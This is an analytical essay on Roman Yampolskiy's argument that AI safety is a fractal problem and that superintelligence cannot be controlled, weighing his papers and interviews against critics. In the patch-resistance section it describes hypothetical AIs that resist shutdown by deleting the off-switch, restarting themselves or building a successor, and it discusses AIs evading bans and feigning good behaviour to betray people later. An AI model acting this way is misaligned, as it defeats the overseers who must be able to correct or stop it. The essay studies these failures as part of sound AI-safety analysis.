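# Roman Yampolskiy's Claim That AI Safety Problems Are Fractal

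## What Yampolskiy claims and where he says it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that making advanced artificial intelligence safe is a fractal problem. A fractal is a shape that shows as much detail at every magnification. A coastline is the usual example. A map of one bay shows inlets that a map of the whole coast leaves out, and a map of one inlet shows coves. Yampolskiy says that, similarly, fixing one weakness in an AI system opens others, and looking closely at one difficulty reveals just as many inside it, some of them impossible to solve. The claim is part of his larger argument that humans cannot control a machine much more intelligent than they are.

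Yampolskiy came to the subject from computer security. According to the biography published with his book *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he founded and directs his university's Cyber Security Lab and once advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. In 2012 he published a paper on confinement, the practice of running a dangerous program on an isolated machine. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said it took him almost a decade to conclude that control of AI was unattainable.

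### The control problem

The fractal claim comes from *On Controllability of AI*, a paper Yampolskiy posted in July 2020. A journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in May 2022. Both are about what he calls the control problem. After collecting nearly forty definitions by other writers, he defined it as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence".

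That superior intelligence may be either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is a system that can do the whole range of intellectual tasks, while superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at most of them. Yampolskiy contrasts both with narrow AI, a program built for one job, such as playing a board game.

Proposals for controlling a superintelligence are of two kinds. Capability control limits the harm the system can do, for example by confining it to a restricted environment or adding an off-switch. Motivational control tries to build a system that doesn't want to do harm. Yampolskiy regards capability control as a stopgap, which leaves the question of how a well-motivated machine would respond to a human order. He answers with an example that also appears in *The Uncontrollability of AI*, Daily Philosophy's plain-language version of the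 paper. A passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, and the car may be under any of four types of control.

| Type of control | What the car does | What the car goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The literal words of the order |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder | The order, plus some common sense |
| Aligned | Pulls in at the first rest stop, guessing that the passenger wants a restroom | A model of what the passenger means |
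| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for any order, because a workout would do the passenger good | Its own judgement of the passenger's interests |

From the top row to the bottom, the passenger decides less and the car decides more. Under explicit control, the human is in charge and can make mistakes, such as stopping in fast traffic. Delegated control removes those mistakes but puts the machine in control. Yampolskiy holds that the two types in between trade safety against control and guarantee neither, and he bases his argument for uncontrollability on this.

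Much of Yampolskiy's claim depends on how strictly he uses the word "control". In the Future of Life Institute's March 2021 interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, Lucas Perry pressed him on this. Perry pointed out that children do well under adults whose reasons they cannot fully follow, so a gap in understanding need not mean that the stronger party works against the weaker. Yampolskiy agreed that a person could hand over decisions to a wiser machine in this way, but he replied that the person would then have surrendered control, and that whether the machine does what the person wants is a separate question. A reader who would be happy with the rest-stop car, or even the gym car, is therefore asking for less than Yampolskiy means by a solution.

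Yampolskiy also limits his analysis to the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself repeatedly, with each version designing a better one. He defends this choice by analogy with cryptography and the theory of computation, where researchers study the worst case because a full solution will take at least as much effort as that case requires. Anyone who could control a self-improving superintelligence could control any simpler system, but simpler systems may be manageable even if the hardest case is hopeless. Yampolskiy leaves most of them for future work, though he concludes that a fixed tic-tac-toe program whose source code a person can check in full is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

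Yampolskiy requires perfection in the hardest case, where the survival of humanity is at stake. He writes that there is no such thing as partial safety in that case. A supply of new problems therefore troubles him much more than it would trouble an ordinary software maker, who expects to ship a product with faults and fix them later.

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can meet a stated set of conditions. The most famous in computing is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, describes them as showing that a problem has no solution "as described in the claim". Turing's theorem, for example, rules out only a procedure that works for all programs, and programmers routinely prove that particular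 programs stop.

Yampolskiy writes that he wants a proof of this mathematical kind for his own conclusion, "where possible". He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who distinguished two uses of "impossible": a proof from stated axioms, and the much weaker "I can't see any way to do that". It is fair to ask whether the fractal claim has such a proof too.

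### The passage of 2020

The claim takes up only a few lines near the end of the paper's Discussion, where it concludes a comparison between narrow and general AI. A narrow system chooses from a finite set of options, so its designers could, at least in theory, find every bad choice and guard against it. A general system may make decisions in any domain, any of them may be a mistake, and nobody can fully test an infinite set of decisions. In *On Controllability of AI* Yampolskiy adds that an infinite number of potential problems will remain "regardless of the number of safety patches". A safety patch is a change to an AI system or its surroundings, made to remove one known way of failing.

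He then turns from accidents to attacks. He argues that someone defending a general system has to secure an unlimited number of points of entry, while an attacker needs to find only one. He adds that every patch or safety mechanism "introduces new vulnerabilities, ad infinitum". This goes further than the point about infinity, which would hold even if every patch were flawless. Yampolskiy describes all AI safety research up to that time as discovering failure modes and writing patches for them, "a fixed set of rules for an infinite set of problems".

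Yampolskiy then compares the problem to a fractal. He writes that however far researchers "zoom in" on it, they keep finding "just as many challenges at all levels". He concludes that the control problem is probably unsolvable, and that it probably also "exhibits fractal impossibility", meaning that "it contains unsolvable sub-problems at all levels of abstraction". A sub-problem is a smaller problem that somebody must solve before a proposed solution to a larger one can work. For example, to make a machine share human values, its designers must first settle whose values those are.

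Engineers usually solve a hard problem by dividing it into smaller and smaller parts until they know how to handle each one. If fractal impossibility is real, this method fails for AI safety, because no amount of division reaches a level where every part has a solution. This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI safety is difficult or will take a long time.

Yampolskiy gives no derivation of the fractal claim in this passage, and he qualifies the conclusion with "likely". Earlier in the paper he gathers evidence against controllability from more than a dozen fields, including economics, software engineering and control theory, and some of that evidence consists of real impossibility results. To show that these unsolvable problems form a fractal, he would have to arrange them in levels, show which problem arises inside which, and show that the pattern continues below the last level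 anyone has examined. He does none of this in the passage. By Yudkowsky's distinction, the fractal claim is still a conjecture, whatever the status of the individual theorems.

Yampolskiy's evidence also concerns a different kind of system from his conclusion. He generalises about patches from the security of existing software and from AI safety research as of 2020, all of it work on systems well short of superintelligence. His conclusion is about a superintelligent machine, which nobody had built. He connects the two with the premise that a more general system has more ways to fail. That premise is plausible, but relying on it makes the record of today's patches indirect evidence.

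Yampolskiy's phrase "just as many challenges" describes the number of challenges, not their difficulty. He never writes in the passage that a new problem is about as hard as the one it came from. Readers can easily infer "comparable difficulty" from the image of a shape that looks alike at every scale, but that is an interpretation. The closest he comes is saying that some subproblems at each level are unsolvable. The rest could be trivial, and a patch that replaced one grave flaw with three trivial ones would fit his count while making everybody safer.

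### Earlier and later versions

Yampolskiy made an earlier version of the argument in his 2018 volume on AI safety and security, which the 2020 paper quotes. He wrote that the trouble with friendly AI is not confined to one hard step, because "all steps on that path are simply impossible". He argued that nobody can program human values into a machine, since they are inconsistent and keep changing. Even if somebody had a fixed and consistent set of values, nobody could verify that a self-improving intelligence would go on respecting it. Any program can also contain bugs, be hacked or suffer a hardware fault. He concluded that the result would at best be a system that is probably safe. In 2018 he presented these obstacles as successive steps, whereas in 2020 he described them as nested inside one another.

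The interview with Perry, eight months after the paper, has the fullest spoken example of zooming in. Yampolskiy asks whose values a developer should align an AI with, one person's or those of eight billion people. If the answer is everyone's, the developer needs a way to combine them, and voting theory has its own impossibility results. Even if an algorithm merged all those preferences, the result might still be unsafe, since most people behave well only within their local moral code. The target also changes, because people change what they want. He told the Future of Life Institute that there is therefore "a kind of fractal nature" to the safety problem, and that the more one zooms in, the more one sees "additional problems with no solutions".

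The interview version differs from the written one in three ways. It leaves out the patches, since nobody in the example repairs anything and analysis alone reveals the new problems. It drops the word "likely". It also says that the problems have no solutions, whereas the paper says that each level has unsolvable subproblems, perhaps among solvable ones. The example supports a weaker claim. Voting theory rules out a method that satisfies every reasonable condition at once, but countries still hold elections with imperfect methods. Whether an imperfect way of combining values would be good enough for a superintelligence depends on whether safety must be perfect, as Yampolskiy demands, and the voting theorems don't establish that.

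The 2022 journal version keeps the fractal passage almost unchanged. Yampolskiy dropped the sentence saying that infinitely many problems remain however many patches are made, but he kept its premise that the space of possible mistakes is infinite, so the argument is much the same. The paper's conclusion also predicts, in terms outsiders can check, that if he is right, "every future safety mechanism will fall short and eventually fail in some way".

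The 2024 book presents the paper's material to a wider public. Its sixth chapter, "Uncontrollability", follows the paper nearly heading by heading, from the types of control problem to a closing discussion. Courthouse News, reporting on the book's release, quoted its warning of "an almost guaranteed event with the potential to cause an existential catastrophe", and the same words appear in Yampolskiy's article for Daily Philosophy. An unsigned blog summary, *The Mirage of Mastery* (2025), also attributes the fractal claim to the book, including the references to security patches and new vulnerabilities at every level of abstraction. The summary is second-hand evidence that the book contains the idea, but it doesn't establish the book's exact wording.

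The most dramatic version dates from September 2025, when Yampolskiy appeared on Steven Bartlett's interview podcast, The Diary of a CEO. He said that when you look closer, you find ten more problems, then a hundred more, all of them impossible to solve. The number of challenges therefore grows tenfold at each magnification, whereas in the 2020 paper it stayed level. A growing field might keep up with a steady supply of problems, but a tenfold increase at every step would overwhelm any field. The later figures are round numbers from a conversation, and Yampolskiy did not say what he had counted, so they should not be read as a finding. The paper remains the more careful statement of his view.

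In September 2026, on The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy used a different comparison, likening controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said its builders would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. By that standard, one mistake would be enough to make the project fail, whether there are ten underlying problems or a hundred.

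## Four different claims in the word fractal

Yampolskiy combines four claims when he calls AI safety fractal, and any of them could be true without the others. The table names each claim and states it as precisely as his 2020 passage allows.

| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Infinite failures | An AGI can fail in infinitely many ways, so no finite number of safety patches covers them all |
| Faulty patches | Every safety patch creates new weaknesses |
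| Endless detail | Each level of detail holds as many problems as the level above it |
| Fractal impossibility | Each level of detail holds at least one problem that nobody can solve |

Only fractal impossibility is a claim that some problems are unsolvable. The other three concern how many problems there are, and even infinitely many problems can share a solution. For example, there are infinitely many addition sums, but children learn one method that solves them all.

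Writing one third as a decimal is a closer parallel. A first attempt, 0.3, is too small by one thirtieth. Adding a digit gives 0.33, which is too small by one three-hundredth, and the next digit leaves another error. Each correction creates a new error and each level holds exactly one, so the claims about faulty patches and endless detail both hold here. Yet every error is easy to correct, and six digits give an answer accurate to a millionth. No finite decimal is exact, but anyone who needs the exact value can write the fraction 1/3.

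### Infinitely many ways to fail

Infinitely many failures imply endless patching only if each patch removes finitely many of them. Often a patch removes infinitely many. If a program crashes whenever a user types a negative number, one line of code that rejects negative numbers prevents every such crash. A general safeguard can work even when nobody knows what will go wrong. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted everything that might sink it.

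*Patch resistance*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives an example from the history of AI. Both burglars and earthquakes set off burglar alarms, so a program should suspect a burglar when the alarm rings and drop the suspicion when it learns of an earthquake. Researchers who tried to write such rules in formal logic needed more and more special cases. Causal models, which record what causes what, made the special cases unnecessary. An endless run of patches may therefore mean only that the programmers are using the wrong tool. According to the page, a similar solution is less likely for human values, because there is probably no simple concept that captures them.

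Even if infinitely many failures remain, the chance that any of them happens may be very small. Let e be a small probability, say one in a million. Suppose the most likely remaining failure has probability e/2, the next e/4, the next e/8, and so on. The sum e/2 + e/4 + e/8 + ... is e, so the chance that at least one of these failures happens is at most one in a million. Here e must be the risk over the machine's whole working life. If e were instead the risk in each decision, a machine that made a million independent decisions would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once.

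Yampolskiy would also reject a one-in-a-million chance of failure, since he demands perfection when human survival is at stake. But then the claim that there are infinitely many safety problems adds nothing to his argument, because he would just as readily reject a machine with a single remaining flaw that gave it the same chance of failing.

Yampolskiy has a better reply, which is that attackers need to find only one way in. The sum above assumes that failures happen by accident, but an intelligent adversary looks for whatever failures remain and can exploit a flaw that ordinary use would almost never trigger. The adversary might also be the AI itself. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky compared testing an AI to drawing balls from a barrel. Enough draws give a good estimate of the mix of colours in that barrel, but not in a second one. When an AI becomes more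 intelligent, he argued, it considers options that it never considered during testing, so its designers are in effect drawing from a different barrel.

This reply is strong, but it has limits. Yudkowsky said in the same talk that a program is not an intelligent adversary "if everything goes right", and that a well-designed AI shouldn't be searching for ways around its safeguards. The machine becomes the attacker only if its designers have failed to give it safe motives. Human attackers remain, and against them, the difficulty of finding flaws matters more than the number of flaws. A long random password works because guessing it takes too long, even though one lucky guess would defeat it. It is harder to rely on this kind of protection against a superintelligence, because nobody can say in advance how quickly it could search.

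### How the new problems add up

The claims of faulty patches and endless detail both leave out the size of the new problems. A simple formula shows why size matters. Suppose the first problem takes one unit of work. Let m be the branching factor, the average number of new problems that solving one problem creates. Let r be the relative difficulty, meaning how hard a new problem is compared with the one whose solution created it.

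Solving the first problem takes one unit of work and creates m problems that take r units each, so the second round takes mr units. Those solutions create m² problems that take r² units each, so the third round takes (mr)². The total is T = 1 + mr + (mr)² + ..., with each round taking mr times as much work as the one before. If mr is below 1, the rounds shrink fast enough for T to be finite. The terms after the first are the whole series multiplied by mr, so T = 1 + mrT, which gives T = 1/(1 − mr). If mr is 1 or more, there is no finite total.

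| Branching factor (m) | Relative difficulty (r) | mr | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 10 units |
| 10 | 1/20 | 1/2 | 2 units |
| 10 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 11 units |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1 | No finite total; every round costs 1 unit |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | No finite total; every round costs ten times the last |

The phrase "just as many" in the 2020 paper, read literally, means a branching factor of 1. The total effort is then finite if new problems are even slightly easier than old ones. The tenfold growth that Yampolskiy described on The Diary of a CEO also gives a finite total if each new problem is less than a tenth as hard as its parent. If each solved problem produces ten new ones, each a twentieth as hard, ten billion problems are open after ten rounds. Solving all of them, and every problem that follows from them, would take 1/512 of the effort of solving the first problem.

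The total work is very sensitive to r. With ten new problems per solution, raising r from 1/11 to 1/10 increases the total from eleven units to infinity. Researchers can estimate the branching factor for ordinary software by counting faulty fixes, but nobody has measured the branching factor or r for a superintelligence.

The formula is also optimistic in some ways. It allows the work per problem to shrink towards zero, but in practice somebody has to notice each flaw, write a fix and test it. If every problem takes at least some fixed minimum amount of work, infinitely many problems take an infinite amount. The formula also doesn't measure danger, and a flaw that takes five minutes to fix can still be deadly until somebody fixes it. Finally, it assumes that every problem has a solution. A single unsolvable problem that nobody can avoid would make the total meaningless, which is why fractal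 impossibility needs a separate argument.

In a real fractal, some quantities can grow without limit while others stay bounded. To draw the Koch snowflake, you start with an equilateral triangle, build a smaller one on the middle third of each side, and repeat on every side of the new figure. Each side becomes four sides, each a third as long, so the edge grows by a factor of 4/3 every round. After 25 rounds it is more than a thousand times its original length, and it keeps growing without limit. The area does not, because the first round adds a third of the original triangle's area and each later round adds only 4/9 as much as the round before. The additions total 3/5, so the area never exceeds 8/5 of the original triangle's. Calling AI safety a fractal therefore leaves open whether the work grows without limit, like the edge, or stays bounded, like the area.

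Yampolskiy's conclusion in *On Controllability of AI* that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts" suggests that the area is the better comparison, at least for danger. If every patch created as much danger as it removed, effort would not make AI safer. He must therefore think that new weaknesses are, on the whole, less serious than the ones they replace, even if they never run out.

### Two researchers who expect fewer or easier problems

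In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy quotes two researchers whose views conflict with the claim of endless detail, or at least with the pessimistic reading of it. He credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with the view that a messy problem "tends to be just a long list of relatively easy tasks". That wording is a paraphrase by Rohin Shah (2020) in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, a newsletter summary of an interview. In the interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said more loosely that messiness makes a problem more likely to be "just a bunch of stuff you have to do".

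Christiano thinks most clean problems, meaning those that can be stated with mathematical precision, are either provably impossible or solvable within a hundred years, and often much sooner. If AI safety proves very hard, he expects that to be because every clean version is impossible, which leaves a messy version that people can work through. His example is factoring, or splitting a large number into its prime factors, where researchers have "hacked away" for decades and kept getting a bit better.

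In terms of the formula, Christiano expects many new problems but a low relative difficulty. He gave no numbers, so his view doesn't establish that the total is finite. Shah also doubted that AI risk was ever a clean problem, because nobody can state it without vague ideas such as what a system is "trying" to do. He thought it might take longer to solve for that reason. Christiano also differs from Yampolskiy on how much safety is enough. He told AI Impacts that a proof that no method works perfectly for every AI, however advanced, would not be "necessarily that damning", because a method might still work almost all the time.

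That interview took place in August 2019 and is a poor guide to what Christiano thinks now. He said then that his views shifted from day to day, and he named evidence that could change them, such as an AI that behaves well only so that it can betray people later.

Yudkowsky took the contrary view in his 2016 talk. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that all the problems examined so far seemed "of limited complexity and non-magical". Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances given 200 years and no penalty for failure, but he expected neither condition to hold. He compared AI alignment to launching a space probe, which may be out of reach when something goes wrong.

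Yudkowsky still held half of this view in 2022, when he wrote that humanity was not on course to solve the problem in time, but that he was not calling it impossible in principle. His institute, MIRI, is well known enough for its pessimism that the subtitle of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an essay on why it is hard to build an AI that accepts correction, is a question about where MIRI's "high" confidence in the difficulty of alignment comes from. Yudkowsky's position is almost the reverse of the decimal example, because he thinks the list of problems is finite and that people will probably run out of time before they finish it.

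Other researchers put more weight on how much work people do than on whether the list of problems ever ends. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved". Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies AI risk, thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%.

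### Similar ideas that claim less

Several older arguments resemble the fractal claim, so support for one of them can easily be mistaken for support for Yampolskiy's. The closest is Yudkowsky's idea of patch resistance. Arbital calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple fixes will only "regenerate" it somewhere else. For example, programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more of its goal by staying on. They penalise the deletion, so the AI allows the shutdown but writes a program that restarts it afterwards. They penalise that too, and the AI builds a second machine to carry on its work while it is off.

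Every fix in this example fails because the AI still has a motive to keep going. Yampolskiy describes patches that create new weaknesses, whereas here the original weakness survives every patch. Removing the motive would end the series of failures. Arbital says that calling a problem patch-resistant "is not to assert that it is unsolvable".

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how such a series can arise. An AI searches for the best way to reach its goal and finds a plan that its programmers dislike. They forbid the plan, and the AI picks the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover. If its goal is human happiness and the programmers forbid it to give people heroin, it gives them cocaine instead. After they ban all known drugs, it starts researching a new one.

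This happens only when the AI is searching for whatever achieves its goal, in a world too complicated for anyone to list all the similar plans, and without an exact definition of what people value. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check the other eight. Arbital therefore recommends letting an AI choose only from a list of approved kinds of plan, which excludes infinitely many bad plans at once. In a comment on the page, Christiano objected that maximising a goal while banning bad methods one at a time "looks totally doomed", so sensible people would build something else. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's alternative designs would end up searching in the same way. Both were arguing about one kind of design, while Yampolskiy's claim covers every safety mechanism.

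The idea that safety measures cause accidents is older than AI safety. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that warnings and safeguards add complexity to a system and so may create new kinds of accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly, and that people shouldn't build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

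Dulac and colleagues accept Yampolskiy's point about backup devices but reject the conclusion. Many safety measures make a system simpler. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong wire. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors so that a mistake in one is less likely to spread. These examples count against the claim that every patch creates new weaknesses. Yampolskiy is more careful in the conclusion of *On Controllability of AI*, where he writes that safety mechanisms "frequently" add targets for attack, and mentions that a feature for correcting an AI could become a back door for intruders. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it allows for some patches that do no harm.

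Yampolskiy also makes an argument about an infinite series, which is easy to confuse with the fractal one. He argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent, so it needs a controller of its own, and so on without end. People would need a controlled super-superintelligence before they could build a controlled superintelligence, which he calls "a contradiction in causality". In this argument each problem leads to just one more, which is harder. In the formula, m is 1 and r is above 1, so the total has no limit.

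The argument depends entirely on the premise that a controller must match what it controls. Shah proposed starting with humans instead. He expected people to be able to understand and oversee systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as themselves, and then to have those systems work on the problem of much stronger ones. If each system can safely oversee a somewhat stronger one, nobody needs to build a super-superintelligence first. Yampolskiy sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely, so he would expect Shah's approach to fail at some point.

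## From fractal problems to the impossibility of control

Yampolskiy's main conclusion, the impossibility thesis, is that nobody can ever build a superintelligence that humans control. People can make AI safer, he thinks, but never fully safe. In *On Controllability of AI* he writes that the trouble is not a failure to find the right design, because "no such design is possible". His argument has four premises:

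1. Controlling a superintelligence requires people to solve certain subproblems. They must predict what the system will do, understand its reasons, verify that it is safe and agree on the values it should follow.
2. Some of these subproblems provably have no solution.
3. If a problem has a necessary part that nobody can solve, nobody can solve the problem.
4. Partial safety is not enough when a single failure could kill everybody.

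The rule about unsolvable parts is plain logic, but it applies only if control requires the version of the subproblem that was proved unsolvable. Most objections to the thesis are that it doesn't. Similarly, a carpenter can't cut a plank to exactly one metre but can still build a good table, because a table doesn't need that precision.

Yampolskiy doesn't use the fractal claim as a premise, and his thesis doesn't depend on it. He writes that "just one argument would suffice", because one unsolvable part is enough to make control impossible. He offers many arguments in case some are wrong. The fractal claim adds that solving one problem would still leave others. He told the Future of Life Institute that it is not as though there were one impossibility and then everything else "just falls neatly into place".

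One example is his own 2019 proposal to give every person a private virtual world, so that billions of people would no longer have to agree on values. He admits that this leaves another problem unsolved, because a superintelligence would still control the computers that run those worlds.

The fractal claim therefore helps the thesis survive even if some obstacles can be overcome. If there were ten independent obstacles, each with an even chance of having a way around it, the chance that all ten had one would be 1 in 1,024. But the obstacles are not independent. Brcic and Yampolskiy trace two of them, that people cannot contain a superintelligence and that they cannot verify one, to the same theorem, so a design that avoided the theorem would remove both. Adding more obstacles also doesn't strengthen the thesis if control doesn't require overcoming them.

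### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy also offers a direct proof, which takes the four types of control one by one. Against explicit control, where the machine follows orders literally, he imagines giving it the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. He took the idea from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the liar paradox, "This sentence is false".

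The proof shows only that no system can obey every order, because some orders contradict themselves. A soldier couldn't obey a self-contradictory order either, and nobody concludes that armies are uncontrollable. An AI that called such orders meaningless and obeyed all sensible ones would be under control in any practical sense. Yampolskiy has since accepted much of this. He and Brcic write in their survey that the proof works in "degenerate conditions", that it covers only explicit control, and that it applies equally to humans, including a person's control over himself.

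Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control responds to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown wiser together. Yampolskiy objects that the AI would then serve an imagined later humanity, whose values people today might hate. That later humanity might even decide that humans would be better off dying out.

He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between these extremes and concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". Complete control does conflict with safety, since people can give dangerous orders. Similarly, a driver with complete control of a car can steer into a wall, but automatic braking makes driving much safer while taking away only a little of that control. Yampolskiy allows that a system with a suitable balance could be "very beneficial" and carry "only a limited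 degree of risk". He and Brcic also ask for more research on whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible, so the direct proof doesn't settle those cases.

### Rice's theorem

The impossibility thesis therefore depends mainly on the subproblems. For verification, Yampolskiy relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property, such as safety.

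To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever do harm. Take any harmless program, and write a second program that runs the first one and then does something harmful. The second program does harm only if the first one stops, so the checker could tell which programs stop. Turing proved that no procedure can do that. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this reasoning in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

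Yampolskiy quotes an answer from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell says "we would be toast" if the task were to control a finished machine of unknown design, but fortunately people get to design the machine. Jaime Sevilla and John Burden made the same point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), written for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Anyone can predict what a program will do if it just prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

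Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply and assumed that a superintelligence might run any program. Sevilla and Burden answer that its designers could build one that doesn't run arbitrary programs. They don't claim that such a system would be easy to predict, and they consider unintended consequences a serious risk.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, agree that the theorem proves too much. It also rules out a general test for whether a program is a calculator, yet calculators work. But they think that a highly intelligent system would probably be able to run any program, and that large language models already can. They therefore want developers to show they can build a highly intelligent system without this ability. That may be too much to ask because, as Sevilla and Burden note, a person with pencil and paper can also carry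 out any program, but people choose which ones to run.

Recent work looks for AI designs whose safety can be determined. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but propose building models only from operations already proved to be aligned. The 2025 journal version has a more confident title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Compilers, which translate code for a computer to run, already use a similar method. They restrict how programmers may write code to guarantee some of its properties in advance, as *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) points out.

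*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that no finite set of rules can approve every safe program, but that exact checking is possible for restricted designs with inputs of a fixed length, because the number of possible inputs is finite. There can still be far too many to check, since a 1,000-bit input has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is more pessimistic. It proves that no algorithm for certifying the safety of a highly expressive AGI can be infallible (it never approves a dangerous system), complete (it approves every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time) at once. The result holds even for machines with finite hardware.

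Developers don't need a complete checker, however. One that rejected most safe systems would still keep people safe if it never approved a dangerous one, and developers need only one approved system. Nobody knows whether a system simple enough to pass could also be superintelligent. Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out, but nobody has built one.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes even the starting point, arguing that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether people can decide if an arbitrary machine is contained or moral. He still calls certainty about a machine's behaviour "a tremendously high bar", because it requires a mathematical proof.

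### Who will build the first AGI

Yampolskiy concedes in the 2020 paper that Russell is right in theory. In practice, he expects the first AGI to come from people who have given safety little thought, which would leave everyone else with something like Russell's machine of unknown design. He estimates the odds from conference attendance. A top machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS drew 10,000 people or more, and a safety workshop there drew up to 100, so he gives safety-minded researchers about a 1% chance of building the first AGI. He then generously counts each of them as ten times as productive as anyone else, which raises their chance to about 9% (1,000 out of 10,900).

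This was a rough estimate even in 2020. It treats everyone at the conference as a potential builder of AGI, although only a few organisations can afford the computing power. How those organisations treat safety matters far more than how many people attend a workshop. Even a carelessly built AGI would be one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't make any particular program impossible to check. An estimate of what developers will probably do also cannot show that a safe design is impossible.

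Yampolskiy could use Russell's own words to make a better reply. Russell says control would also be hopeless if people used methods that guarantee they won't understand the result, such as copying a human brain or simulating evolution. Developers train large neural networks on data instead of writing the rules by hand. Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that showing somebody the numbers inside such a network explains nothing. If training is the kind of method Russell had in mind, his answer doesn't cover the systems people actually build.

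### Arrow's theorem

Yampolskiy's argument about agreement on values relies partly on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose three voters rank three options, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each option loses a majority vote to another.

Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions. First, if everybody prefers one option to another, the group must too. Second, how the group ranks two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. Third, no single voter may always get their way.

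The theorem rules out only this combination of conditions, so some voting methods may still be acceptable. Brcic and Yampolskiy class it as a trade-off, in which people have to give up at least one desirable property. Safety also may not require a complete ranking of everything people value. Fox suggests starting with wishes that nearly everybody shares, such as keeping some control over intelligent machines. Yampolskiy notes that a few people would welcome human extinction, but a voting method can overrule them. Harder disagreements would remain, such as how to share the benefits of AI, but they need not be fatal.

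### Whether control requires prediction and understanding

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The same paper contains a good reason to doubt that control requires this kind of prediction. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Safety likewise depends on predicting the kind of outcome, which people can sometimes do without predicting any of the moves. Yampolskiy accepts that some predictions are possible, which is why he thinks people can make AI safer.

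Chess is an easy case, though, because programmers wrote the aim of winning into Deep Blue. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that modern systems learn their aims in training, and that the trainers may misjudge what a system has learned. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes or to like red. If it likes red, it might find some paint in the outside world and start painting the ground red.

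They also argue that nobody can predict even the kind of outcome. If there were a simple test for whether an AI will act safely, the AI could run it on itself and know the result of its own deliberation in advance, which they think is impossible. This seems too strong, because knowing that a decision will be safe requires much less than knowing the decision. A person who hasn't decided what to cook for dinner can still be confident that she won't poison her guests.

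Yampolskiy argues that any explanation simple enough for a human to understand leaves out most of what mattered. For example, a bank's program might weigh 100 facts about an applicant, while the bank blames the refusal on bad credit. Perry responded to this argument with a comparison to children, who do well under adults they cannot fully understand. Yampolskiy answered that the child is not in control. He makes the same point in the 2020 paper, where he says that humanity must choose between being cared for and being free.

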